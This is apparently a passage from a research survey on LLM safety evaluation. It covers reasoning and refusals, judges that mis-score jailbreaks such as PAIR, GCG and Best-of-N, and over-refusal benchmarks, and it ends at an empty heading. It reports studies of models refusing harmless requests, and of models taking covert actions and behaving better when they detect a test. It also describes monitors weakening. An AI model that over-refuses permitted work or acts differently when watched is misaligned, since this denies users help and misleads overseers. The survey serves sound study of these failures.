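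If a model applies rules as it reasons, its reasoning should affect the outcome, at least in difficult cases. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were chosen to be hard because these models already did nearly perfectly on standard tests.

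A linear probe trained on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The first word alone was nearly useless as a predictor, so the information was in the activations rather than the visible text.

Next, they sampled eight lines of reasoning for each prompt, cut them off at different points and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among those eight, the measure of disagreement is

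$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin flips would average 0.875. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, every model averaged below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give.

Turning reasoning off left the majority decision unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change the decision, it never reduced both refusals of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi complied more often with both harmless and harmful prompts, while GPT-OSS refused both more often.

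In 15% to 34% of the reasoning samples, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final responses before and after each switch, and found no significant change in the refusal rate for 71% to 92% of switches. When the rate did change significantly, it nearly always moved in the direction the text suggested. This fits with Yong and Bach's evidence that particular sentences can have real effects, but such sentences seem to be uncommon.

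An early decision doesn't prove that a model ignores its rules. Someone who knows a rule well may recognise a violation immediately and explain it afterwards, and Ri and colleagues accept that some prompts need no deliberation. Their results on safety training are harder to reconcile with careful rule-following. They fine-tuned all four models on STAR-1:

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Gap in refusal rates, before and after |
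|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% to 41.0% | 6.0% to 45.5% | 7.1 to 13.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% to 39.2% | 21.2% to 49.8% | 8.2 to 11.0 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% to 35.8% | 38.5% to 45.3% | 14.2 to 18.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% to 71.7% | 44.9% to 14.8% | 28.6 to 13.5 points |

The last column shows the gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that can't tell them apart has a gap of zero, however often it refuses. Training on STAR-1 cut Qwen's attack success rate by more than half, but most of that drop came from refusing more prompts of both kinds, and the gap grew by only 6.4 points. Training on the same examples made GPT-OSS much more compliant and halved its gap.

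The gaps would probably be wider in everyday use, because the prompts are deliberately difficult. Ri and colleagues also tested only open models of moderate size, and STAR-1 fine-tuning is a much smaller intervention than OpenAI's full method. The results are stronger evidence against training on small sets of borrowed reasoning than against deliberative alignment as OpenAI practises it.

A model's answer also doesn't always follow from its reasoning. About 15% of the errors that Hu, Datla and colleagues found in their reasoning-trained model combined correct reasoning with an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning with a safe one. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* argues more generally that the written scratchpad isn't quite the model's true reasoning. Testers therefore still have to check what the model does, even when the argument in its scratchpad is sensible.

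### Deliberative alignment against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study that applied deliberative alignment to scheming. A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception and covert action, then tested them in environments unlike the training environments.

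After the training, covert actions became much rarer but didn't disappear. The models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that believing this made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests. Using held-out environments couldn't determine whether it did, because models may still recognise a new environment as a test.

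### Why a recognised test is a weak held-out test

Held-out tests are meant to predict behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of test cases as tests and mistakes a share $d$ of real cases for tests. Let its failure rate be $a$ when it thinks it is being tested and $b$ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, the failure rates are

$$F_{\text{test}}=ra+(1-r)b,\qquad F_{\text{use}}=da+(1-d)b,$$

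so the test understates failures in use by

$$F_{\text{use}}-F_{\text{test}}=(r-d)(b-a).$$

With $r=0.9$, $d=0.1$, $a=1\%$ and $b=10\%$, the measured failure rate is 1.9% and the true rate in use is 9.1%. More test cases of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but would not close the gap.

The error disappears if the model behaves identically in both situations ($a=b$) or can't tell them apart ($r=d$). Keeping the test material out of training guarantees neither. Even if a developer holds out every request, attack and environment, the training and test cases can still all look like artificial safety exercises. The model may learn to behave well whenever a case looks that way, which leaves real use as the unfamiliar case.

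OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers that evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show that it changed its behaviour, but it can greatly weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. If a model has no failures in 1,000 cases, the upper limit on its failure rate would normally be about 0.4%. If it suspects a test in 960 of those cases and a sceptic disregards them, only 40 remain, and the limit rises to 8.8%. Even those 40 may not be representative, because a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning.

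Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by giving simulated tools realistic responses and data, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. They can also present the same situation with and without obvious signs of a test, which estimates $b-a$ directly. OpenAI supplements static tests by monitoring its models during training and internal use, and by having auditing agents look for misbehaviour. Internal use involves real tasks, though staff may use a model differently from the public. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before their release, that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

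### Rule-following or familiar-looking reasoning

The results so far fit two accounts of what models learn from training to reason about a specification. They may learn rules and apply them to new cases, or they may learn to write text that looks like safety reasoning, usually followed by a refusal, when a request resembles the ones in training.

The best evidence that models follow rules is the broad improvement in Llama 2 from safety examples that include reasoning, along with the gains against PAIR and OpenAI's results on both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. But a model could achieve much of this by decoding or restating a request and then recognising a familiar kind of harm. The STAR-1 results favour this explanation for small open models. Fifty examples were enough to restore refusals, a thousand mostly changed how readily models refused, and many reversals in the reasoning had no detectable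 effect on the answer. The o-series results do not clearly favour either explanation, because both predict success on held-out languages and encodings.

Holding out a subject area wouldn't necessarily show whether a model is applying written rules either. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate* describes a related method that uses reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Because training on traits also spread good behaviour to new areas, similar transfer after deliberative alignment wouldn't prove that the model was applying the rules.

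A better split would hold out a rule. Researchers could train two models on the same examples and teach them specifications that differ in one rule, which forbids something in one version and permits it in the other. Both models would learn the text of their rule, but neither would see a worked example of a request that it covers. The researchers would then send both models the same requests of that kind. If $q_1$ is the refusal rate of the model whose rule forbids them and $q_0$ that of the model whose rule permits them, then

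$$q_1-q_0$$

is the effect of the rule. A model that applies its rules should give a difference close to 1, and one that has only learned what safety reasoning looks like should give a difference close to 0.

The rule should be fairly arbitrary, such as a ban on recommending products by name. If the rule instead banned helping with weapons, a model could refuse because of what it had learned elsewhere, and the two accounts would again predict the same result. An arbitrary rule about an ordinary subject also makes the requests look less like a safety test.

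A small difference could still mean that the rule was too hard to apply. The researchers could check this by repeating the test with the rule in the prompt. If the models then followed the rule, their earlier failure would lie in recalling it or judging it relevant.

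## Which judge decides whether an attack succeeded

A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but an answer that isn't a refusal may contain dangerous instructions, general advice or nonsense, and a judge has to decide which of these count as a successful attack. Two teams using different judges can therefore run the same attack on the same model, collect the same answers and report very different attack success rates.

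### Four kinds of judge

A keyword rule searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it ignores the rest of what the answer contains. When Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels on 300 responses, the keyword rule agreed with people on 56.0%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had labelled 190 of those responses harmless, so a judge that called everything harmless would have agreed on 63%.

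HarmBench uses a fine-tuned classifier, a language model trained on labelled examples, to judge whether a response is an instance of a given behaviour. The classifier can make serious errors on text unlike its training examples. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that the classifier consistently labelled safe answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions as harmful, including an answer to a question about an American football player's ranking.

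A prompted model is a general-purpose model given written instructions for judging. Researchers can easily change the instructions or the model, so two papers that name the same method may use judges that make different errors. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed with people on more than 90% of Chao and colleagues' 300 responses.

Researchers usually check the other three against human judgement, but human judges also need a definition of harm, and some answers are hard to classify under any definition. In a human audit of 500 responses, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) set aside 37 as unsure.

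### Willingness to comply or useful content

A judge may count an attack as successful when the model is willing to comply, or only when the answer would help an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue for the second standard. Their StrongREJECT score rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so a compliant answer with no useful content scores about as low as a refusal.

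To compare judges, they had five people rate each of 1,361 responses from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Judge | Average overstatement | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
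| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human raters' ranking. The keyword rule's negative value means it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals often make its answers worse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak can only change the quality of its answers. Across 37 jailbreaks, those that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse.

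Translation attacks show how much the standard matters. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues later ran eight attacks on three small models and scored them in three ways. The table gives average success rates for four of the attacks:

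| Attack | Keyword rule | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive paraphrase | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under Qwen3. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal, so the keyword rule counts them as successful attacks.

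The classifier was much stricter than Qwen3 on fiction and persuasion but more lenient on translation, so no single adjustment would convert one judge's rates into the other's. The table also compares whole judging procedures, because when an attack had several responses, a separate model chose one for the classifier to judge, while Qwen3 scored them all and the highest score counted.

*GuidedBench* (2025) sorts false successes into four types. The model may begin to agree and then refuse, give general advice without the key steps, rephrase the request, or misunderstand its purpose.

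Whether an answer contains useful content is the better measure of how dangerous a model is now. But a more capable model with the same weakness could give a much more useful answer, so the model's willingness to answer may be the better measure of whether the safety training worked.

### How accuracy changes with the test set

Judges have held-out tests too, and their results also depend on what the testers hold out. People have checked the HarmBench classifier on several sets of responses:

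| Human-labelled responses | Classifier's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's own validation set, 596 responses | 90.1% |
| JailbreakQR, 400 responses | 88.3% |
| JailbreakBench, 300 responses | 78.3% |
| Flagged answers to direct requests, Gemma 27B | up to 58% |
| Flagged answers to direct requests, Llama 3.1 8B | as low as 45% |

The first figure comes from *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) and the second from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). The JailbreakBench set includes 100 responses to harmless prompts, and the classifier wrongly flagged many of them. The last two rows come from a much less favourable audit, which tested judges only on responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful.

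Mu's study is the best evidence that judges can work well. It compared six judging methods on two human-labelled sets, using the same underlying model for the five methods that need one. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. JADES, a newer method, had the highest agreement, at 92.3% and 95.2%. It breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

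The second set is a fairly demanding test because it contains no refusals, and people labelled only 73 of its 330 responses as successful attacks. A judge that labelled every response a failed attack would agree with people on 78% of them. JailbreakBench's judging method agreed with them on 85.5%, but more than a third of the responses it flagged as successful attacks were false alarms.

### The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

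*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) reported that judges did little better than chance on the outputs of real attacks. The researchers attacked four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, on 100 HarmBench behaviours, using methods including repeated direct requests, GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, PAIR and Best-of-N.

The researchers and hired labellers rated 6,642 responses from 1 to 5 and counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The scale measures compliance, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. A check of 90 hired labellers' assignments found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful, so labelling mistakes can't explain most of the disagreement with judges.

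They then compared four automated judges on 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack. The judges' average accuracy was about 57%, though one figure caption gives 53%, and guessing would give 50%. Changing a judge's threshold for calling a response harmful didn't solve the problem. For JailJudge, one of the four, the AUC on Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

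A vote among several judges didn't solve it either. If a fraction $p$ of the judges call a response harmful, the study measures their agreement as

$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With four judges, $S$ is 1 when all of them agree, 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. On several behaviours, the average $S$ was close to 1 but the judges were usually wrong. If four judges made independent errors and each was right 57% of the time, a unanimous verdict would be right about 76% of the time. The judges must therefore share some of their mistakes. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of all responses, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that every other judge got wrong.

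### What the audit's sample leaves out

The near-chance accuracy applies to a heavily filtered sample. The researchers first scored every response with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, then had humans label only the responses it flagged. They did this to save time, since an attack such as Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts on one request and most fail.

This filter can make a good judge look useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so it is right 90% of the time. If we keep only the 180 flagged responses, half of them are harmful. A second judge that makes the same decisions would call all 180 harmful and score 50%, although it is right on 90% of the original 1,000. Real judges share only some of their errors, so their scores would fall less sharply.

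The audit therefore shows that when one judge flags a response to an attack, asking another is a poor way to check the first. This is a serious problem because attack success rates are calculated from flagged responses. The audit doesn't show that judges are right half the time on ordinary output.

The sample also can't show how much harm the StrongREJECT judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had rated harmless. Schwinn and Geisler's small manual check of their embedding attack had included both responses rated harmful and responses rated harmless.

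The paper also probably contains a printing error. It lists 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but gives these as 78% and 22% of the total, when the counts work out to about 22% and 78%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harmfulness ratings. If so, only about one in five of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful.

StrongREJECT's method looks much better in Mu's results than in the audit. Mu's published scores on the set without refusals imply that about 81% of the method's flags were correct. But Mu gave the written criteria to a 27-billion-parameter model, while the audit's filter was a fine-tuned model with about two billion parameters. The responses also came from different models and attacks, so the gap doesn't show how much the judge's size matters.

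Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues propose using only the 41 behaviours on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. They used the same labels to select the behaviours and to measure the improvement, so the gain on new responses may be smaller. A benchmark restricted to harms that are easy to judge would also leave out some subtle ones.

### Correcting a success rate for precision

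A judge's precision is the share of its flagged responses that really are harmful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues use it to correct success rates:

$$\text{expected success rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\text{precision}.$$

Suppose attack A has a reported success rate of 90% and attack B has 40%. If the judge's precision is 20% on A's responses and 70% on B's, the expected rates are 18% and 28%, making B the stronger attack. Something similar happened in the case the researchers highlight, where Best-of-N had the highest reported rate of any attack but the lowest after correction. Best-of-N is especially prone to false alarms because it makes many attempts, and the judge can wrongly mark any of them as a success.

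But multiplying by precision can lower an attack's success rate too much when the attack has many flagged responses to the same request, because the calculation treats each broken behaviour as having only one. With ten independent flagged responses per behaviour and a precision of 20%, the chance that at least one is harmful is 89%. Attack A's expected rate would then be about 80%, well ahead of B's if B still had only one flagged response per behaviour. Flagged responses to the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate probably lies between 80% and the rate found by multiplying by precision. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. Their highlighted result shows that Best-of-N's lead was unreliable, but it doesn't establish that Best-of-N was the weakest attack.

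Precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, also depends on the judge. *Escaping Alignment* audited 500 responses from a test of 10,000 random variations per prompt on one small Qwen model. Only 14% of the responses flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's classifier.

The correction also leaves out harm that the judge misses. With the earlier notation, where $\alpha$ is the true rate for single attempts and $t$ is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches (its recall), the reported rate times precision equals $t\alpha$. To recover $\alpha$, a tester has to divide by recall:

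$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported rate}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Gao's results show how much this matters. People had labelled about 45% of the 596 responses in HarmBench's validation set harmful. The published precision and recall imply the following rates for the same responses:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate the judge would report | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
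| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision gives nearly the right rate for the HarmBench classifier. It barely changes the rates from the two Qwen judges, because they missed most of the harmful responses, even though most of what they flagged was harmful. A paper that used the smallest judge could report a 3% success rate when people judged nearly half of the same responses harmful. Gao used small models with one short prompt, so the table is a poor guide to larger judges. The HarmBench classifier's developers had also used this dataset to validate it.

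The classifier's recall isn't always so high. In *Escaping Alignment*, it identified only 30% of the harmful responses that it or Granite had flagged, while Granite identified 85%. Comparing the two on precision alone would make the classifier look far better than Granite.

### Changes in style

Safety training often changes how a model writes, which can change the judge's verdict even if the content is equally harmful. To measure this, Eiras and colleagues took 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person relabelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time.

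When responses were written as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones (36%), up from 6 (12%). ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, missed 70%, up from 50%. WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12% in the results table, although the paper's text gives the increase as 12 points. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful responses but raised more false alarms. All four judges were slightly more accurate when responses were formatted as bullet points.

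An effect of this size could distort a comparison of defences. If two models each gave harmful answers 40% of the time, one in plain prose and the other in stories, the classifier's error rates from this experiment would produce measured attack success rates of about 48% and 34%. A tester would credit the second model's training with a 14-point improvement that came entirely from its style.

### Errors on defended models

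*A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't test models with adversarial training or circuit breakers, but Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues point out that circuit breakers may make judging even harder because they cause a model to produce broken text. Such text can contain words from the request without forming a usable answer. Nguyen and colleagues found similar incoherent responses when they sampled Llama 2 a hundred times per request. Their attack succeeded on every request according to the keyword rule, but on 42% according to a rough manual count.

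*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) checked the HarmBench judge's decisions by hand and found a false-positive rate of 43% for a circuit-breaker model and 3% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The same measured success rate on both models would therefore imply quite different true success rates. Because false positives count failed attacks as successes, they make circuit breakers look weaker than they are.

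But a broken answer can still be harmful. The paper's sample of successful attacks on Cygnet includes many answers that give some relevant information and then end with a notice that the system has cut the model off. The reviewers counted an attack as successful if it produced even a small piece of new information useful to an attacker. A judge that requires a complete answer would probably count fewer of these as successes, so the choice of standard affects Cygnet's results more than those of a model that either refuses or answers in full.

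In their position paper on safety evaluations, Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge on a much larger scale, using 5.27 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as they expected from its stricter standard, but the gap varied. It reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and it differed even among four models built on the same Mistral 7B. Subtracting a fixed amount from one judge's rates therefore wouldn't reproduce the other's. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

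### Can a change of judge reverse a ranking of defences?

Beyer and colleagues say that disagreements between judges can change rankings, but they don't name two defences that swapped places. Their closest example compares OpenAI's o1, trained with specification reasoning, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a gap that would appear by chance about 38% of the time. o1 still ranked higher, but the human ratings gave little evidence that it was safer on this test.

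In Nguyen and colleagues' results, changing the judge changed the order of the models under the PAIR attack. The fine-tuned classifier gave success rates of 60% on Llama 2, 44% on Vicuna and 34% on Qwen3, while Qwen3-30B, judging by StrongREJECT's criteria, gave 8%, 34% and 20%. Llama 2 went from least safe to safest. However, each rate covers only 50 requests, and no two models are clearly separated in one direction by one judge and in the opposite direction by the other. When success rates are averaged over all eight attacks, the three judging procedures rank the models in the same order, with Llama 2 the safest and Vicuna the least safe.

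R2D2 is another near case. The past-tense attack's success rate against it was 98%, 56% or 79%, depending on the judge. That was higher than the rate against GPT-4o mini under one judge and lower under the other two, but the gaps in R2D2's favour were small enough to be due to chance. The two models also differ in much more than their safety training.

For safety training methods, these studies show that changing only the judge altered the measured rates, but none reports that it reversed the ranking of two methods. The judging procedure did clearly reverse rankings of attacks. Translation, for example, fell from first place to last.

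A different judge could easily reverse R2D2's narrow lead over circuit breakers on GCG. It probably wouldn't reverse R2D2's 36.6-point deficit on PAIR, which is larger than any gap between judges that Beyer and colleagues found.

To find out directly, researchers could save the responses from several defences, score them all with several judges, and have people label a sample of flagged and unflagged responses for each defence. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) already reports false positives and false negatives separately for each target model and type of harm, based on 600 human-labelled responses. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for every new attack or defence. If 80 of 100 flagged responses proved harmful, the 95% interval for precision would run from 71% to 87%. That is narrow enough to reveal a problem like the one with circuit breakers, but too wide to settle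 a ranking that depends on a few points.

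## Which harmless prompts measure over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without a test of over-refusal. Such a test sends the model harmless requests and counts how many it refuses. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the usual definition of over-refusal, which is withholding a helpful answer even though a safe and plausible one exists.

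Testers have to measure over-refusal separately because they can't infer it from attack results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (−0.03, 95% interval roughly −0.46 to 0.41). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

Harmless prompts are also split into training and test sets. Most safety training includes harmless examples to keep the model useful, and the prompts in the over-refusal test may come from the same dataset as those examples or look very similar to them.

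### Ordinary and borderline prompts

Three sets of harmless prompts appear most often in this literature:

- WildChat is a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A sample from it estimates how often ordinary users would meet a refusal.
- XSTest has 250 harmless prompts written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. They contain alarming words or topics, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.
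- OR-Bench uses an automated pipeline to produce borderline prompts in much larger numbers.

A defence can cause almost no over-refusal on one kind of prompt and much more on another. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add safety text to the prompt. Both led to refusals on under 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but they raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 points. Results can differ even between two sets of safety-related prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a prompt that primes the model to refuse led it to decline 39% of harmless requests matched to harmful ones, and 86% of a sample from OR-Bench.

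XSTest no longer separates current models well. The six models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. Some refusals also come from the provider's separate filter instead of the model. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%.

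*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier is the wrong tool for counting refusals, because a refusal is safe text. Searching for stock refusal phrases works better, but it misses the gibberish that circuit breakers can produce, so Zou and colleagues also checked how improbable the text was.

### Circuit breakers on WildChat and OR-Bench

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. These increases looked small because R2D2 refused 10.6% of the same requests and Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

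An outside check in 2024 found that Llama 3 refused 38.5% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 4% on a different set of harmless prompts. Claude 3 Opus refused only 9% of the OR-Bench prompts, although it had refused more often than Llama 3 on the other set.

This is partly because many WildChat refusals have nothing to do with danger. Claude often declined to write about copyrighted characters, or asked for clarification, which was counted as a refusal. The circuit-breaker model was more sensitive to alarming phrases. It refused to help someone get treatment for Covid when the request included "without breaking the law".

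A claim of improved safety usually implies that the training taught the model to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones. OR-Bench tests this better than WildChat does, although WildChat is a better guide to what most users will experience.

XSTest can't establish whether the original circuit-breaker models over-refuse, because Zou and colleagues put it in the retain set, the examples on which training tries to keep the model unchanged. A good score would show that the model had kept its behaviour on those prompts, but not that it would answer other borderline ones.

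Lu and colleagues tested circuit breakers trained with extra multi-turn data on both sets, alongside ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. The share of harmless prompts refused was:

| Model | XSTest: fine-tuning | XSTest: circuit breakers | OR-Bench: fine-tuning | OR-Bench: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.2% | 23.6% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0% | 20.6% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
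| Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 45.2% | 29.3% | 55.0% |

With circuit breakers, all three models refuse less on XSTest and more on OR-Bench, but the two differences are not both clearly larger than chance on any single model. The original retain set includes XSTest prompts, which would help explain the pattern if Lu and colleagues kept that set.

Lu and colleagues' own method, X-Boundary, benefited from a similar overlap. It trains on 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench's larger collection, after filtering out test prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, simply adding such prompts to circuit-breaker training cut refusals from 34.0% to 6.3% on OR-Bench, but only from 20.4% to 18.0% on XSTest. Lu and colleagues suggest that the added prompts resemble OR-Bench because language models wrote both, whereas people wrote XSTest.

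X-Boundary returned Llama 3's refusal rate on OR-Bench to 8%, but this result therefore comes from the kind of prompts used in its training. On PHTest, another machine-written set, the X-Boundary model refused 28.7% of prompts, well below the 52.0% for circuit breakers but about twice the original model's 13.7%.

*AnchorRep* (2026) uses a cleaner test because its 500 FalseReject prompts don't overlap with its training data. The same defence lowered refusals of these prompts by 8.0 points on Mistral and raised them by 12.8 points on Vicuna.

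### Better discrimination or more refusals?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people's judgements, separates a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its general readiness to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Discrimination is

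$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution. If training only makes the model readier to refuse, $d'$ stays the same. When the refusal rate on harmless requests rises from $F$ to $F'$, the rate on harmful ones should then become

$$H'=\Phi\big(z(H)+z(F')-z(F)\big).$$

This gives a rough estimate of how far circuit breakers would have lowered attack success on Llama 3 through extra refusals alone. The last two columns use the rise in refusals on WildChat and on OR-Bench, and count every failed attack as a refusal:

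| Test | Original model | Circuit breakers | Extra refusals alone (WildChat) | Extra refusals alone (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 71.1% | 33.5% |

Extra refusals explain less than half of the improvement against GCG attacks when measured on harmless prompts from WildChat, but could explain nearly all of it when measured on OR-Bench. They don't explain the improvement against prefilling attacks on either set, so circuit breakers evidently do more than make the model cautious.

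The estimates assume that the model places requests on a single scale of apparent harmfulness, with normal distributions of equal width. This is too simple here, because changing only the threshold would shift $z(F)$ equally on both sets, but the shift is 0.48 on WildChat and 1.46 on OR-Bench. The training apparently pushed borderline prompts much further towards refusal than ordinary ones. This fits Lu and colleagues' activation plots, in which circuit breakers leave some borderline harmless examples mixed in with harmful ones.

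### How knowledge tests missed R2D2's refusals

Mazeika and colleagues originally concluded that R2D2 "retains high performance on benign tasks", based on its conversation scores. Its knowledge scores also look normal. *MIXAT* shows what happens when the harmless test consists of requests that a model might refuse:

| Training of Zephyr 7B | MMLU score | Harmless commands answered | XSTest prompts answered |
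|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 56.1% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 56.4% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| Continuous | 54.8% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Mixed | 55.8% | 97.5% | 74.0% |

R2D2 and the paraphrase-trained model had the same at-least-one attack success rate (77.5%) and nearly the same MMLU score, but one answered a third of the XSTest prompts and the other answered almost all of them.

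Xhonneux and colleagues explain why MMLU scores did not reveal R2D2's over-refusal. Testers usually run attacks with the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, but run MMLU without it, so R2D2 could refuse heavily as a chatbot and still score well on MMLU. When *MIXAT* added the template, R2D2's MMLU score fell to 47.8%, while the original Zephyr's barely changed.

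They also found that R2D2's refusals can depend on grammar. HarmBench phrases its requests as commands, and R2D2 refuses "Tell me a story" but answers the same request when it begins "Could you please". It also answered a harmful request phrased this way. To measure this effect, they wrote the 40 harmless commands in the table. Their continuous model passes that test easily but refuses about half of XSTest, so the test detects R2D2's tendency to refuse commands but can miss other kinds of over-refusal.

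### Refusing fiction and role play

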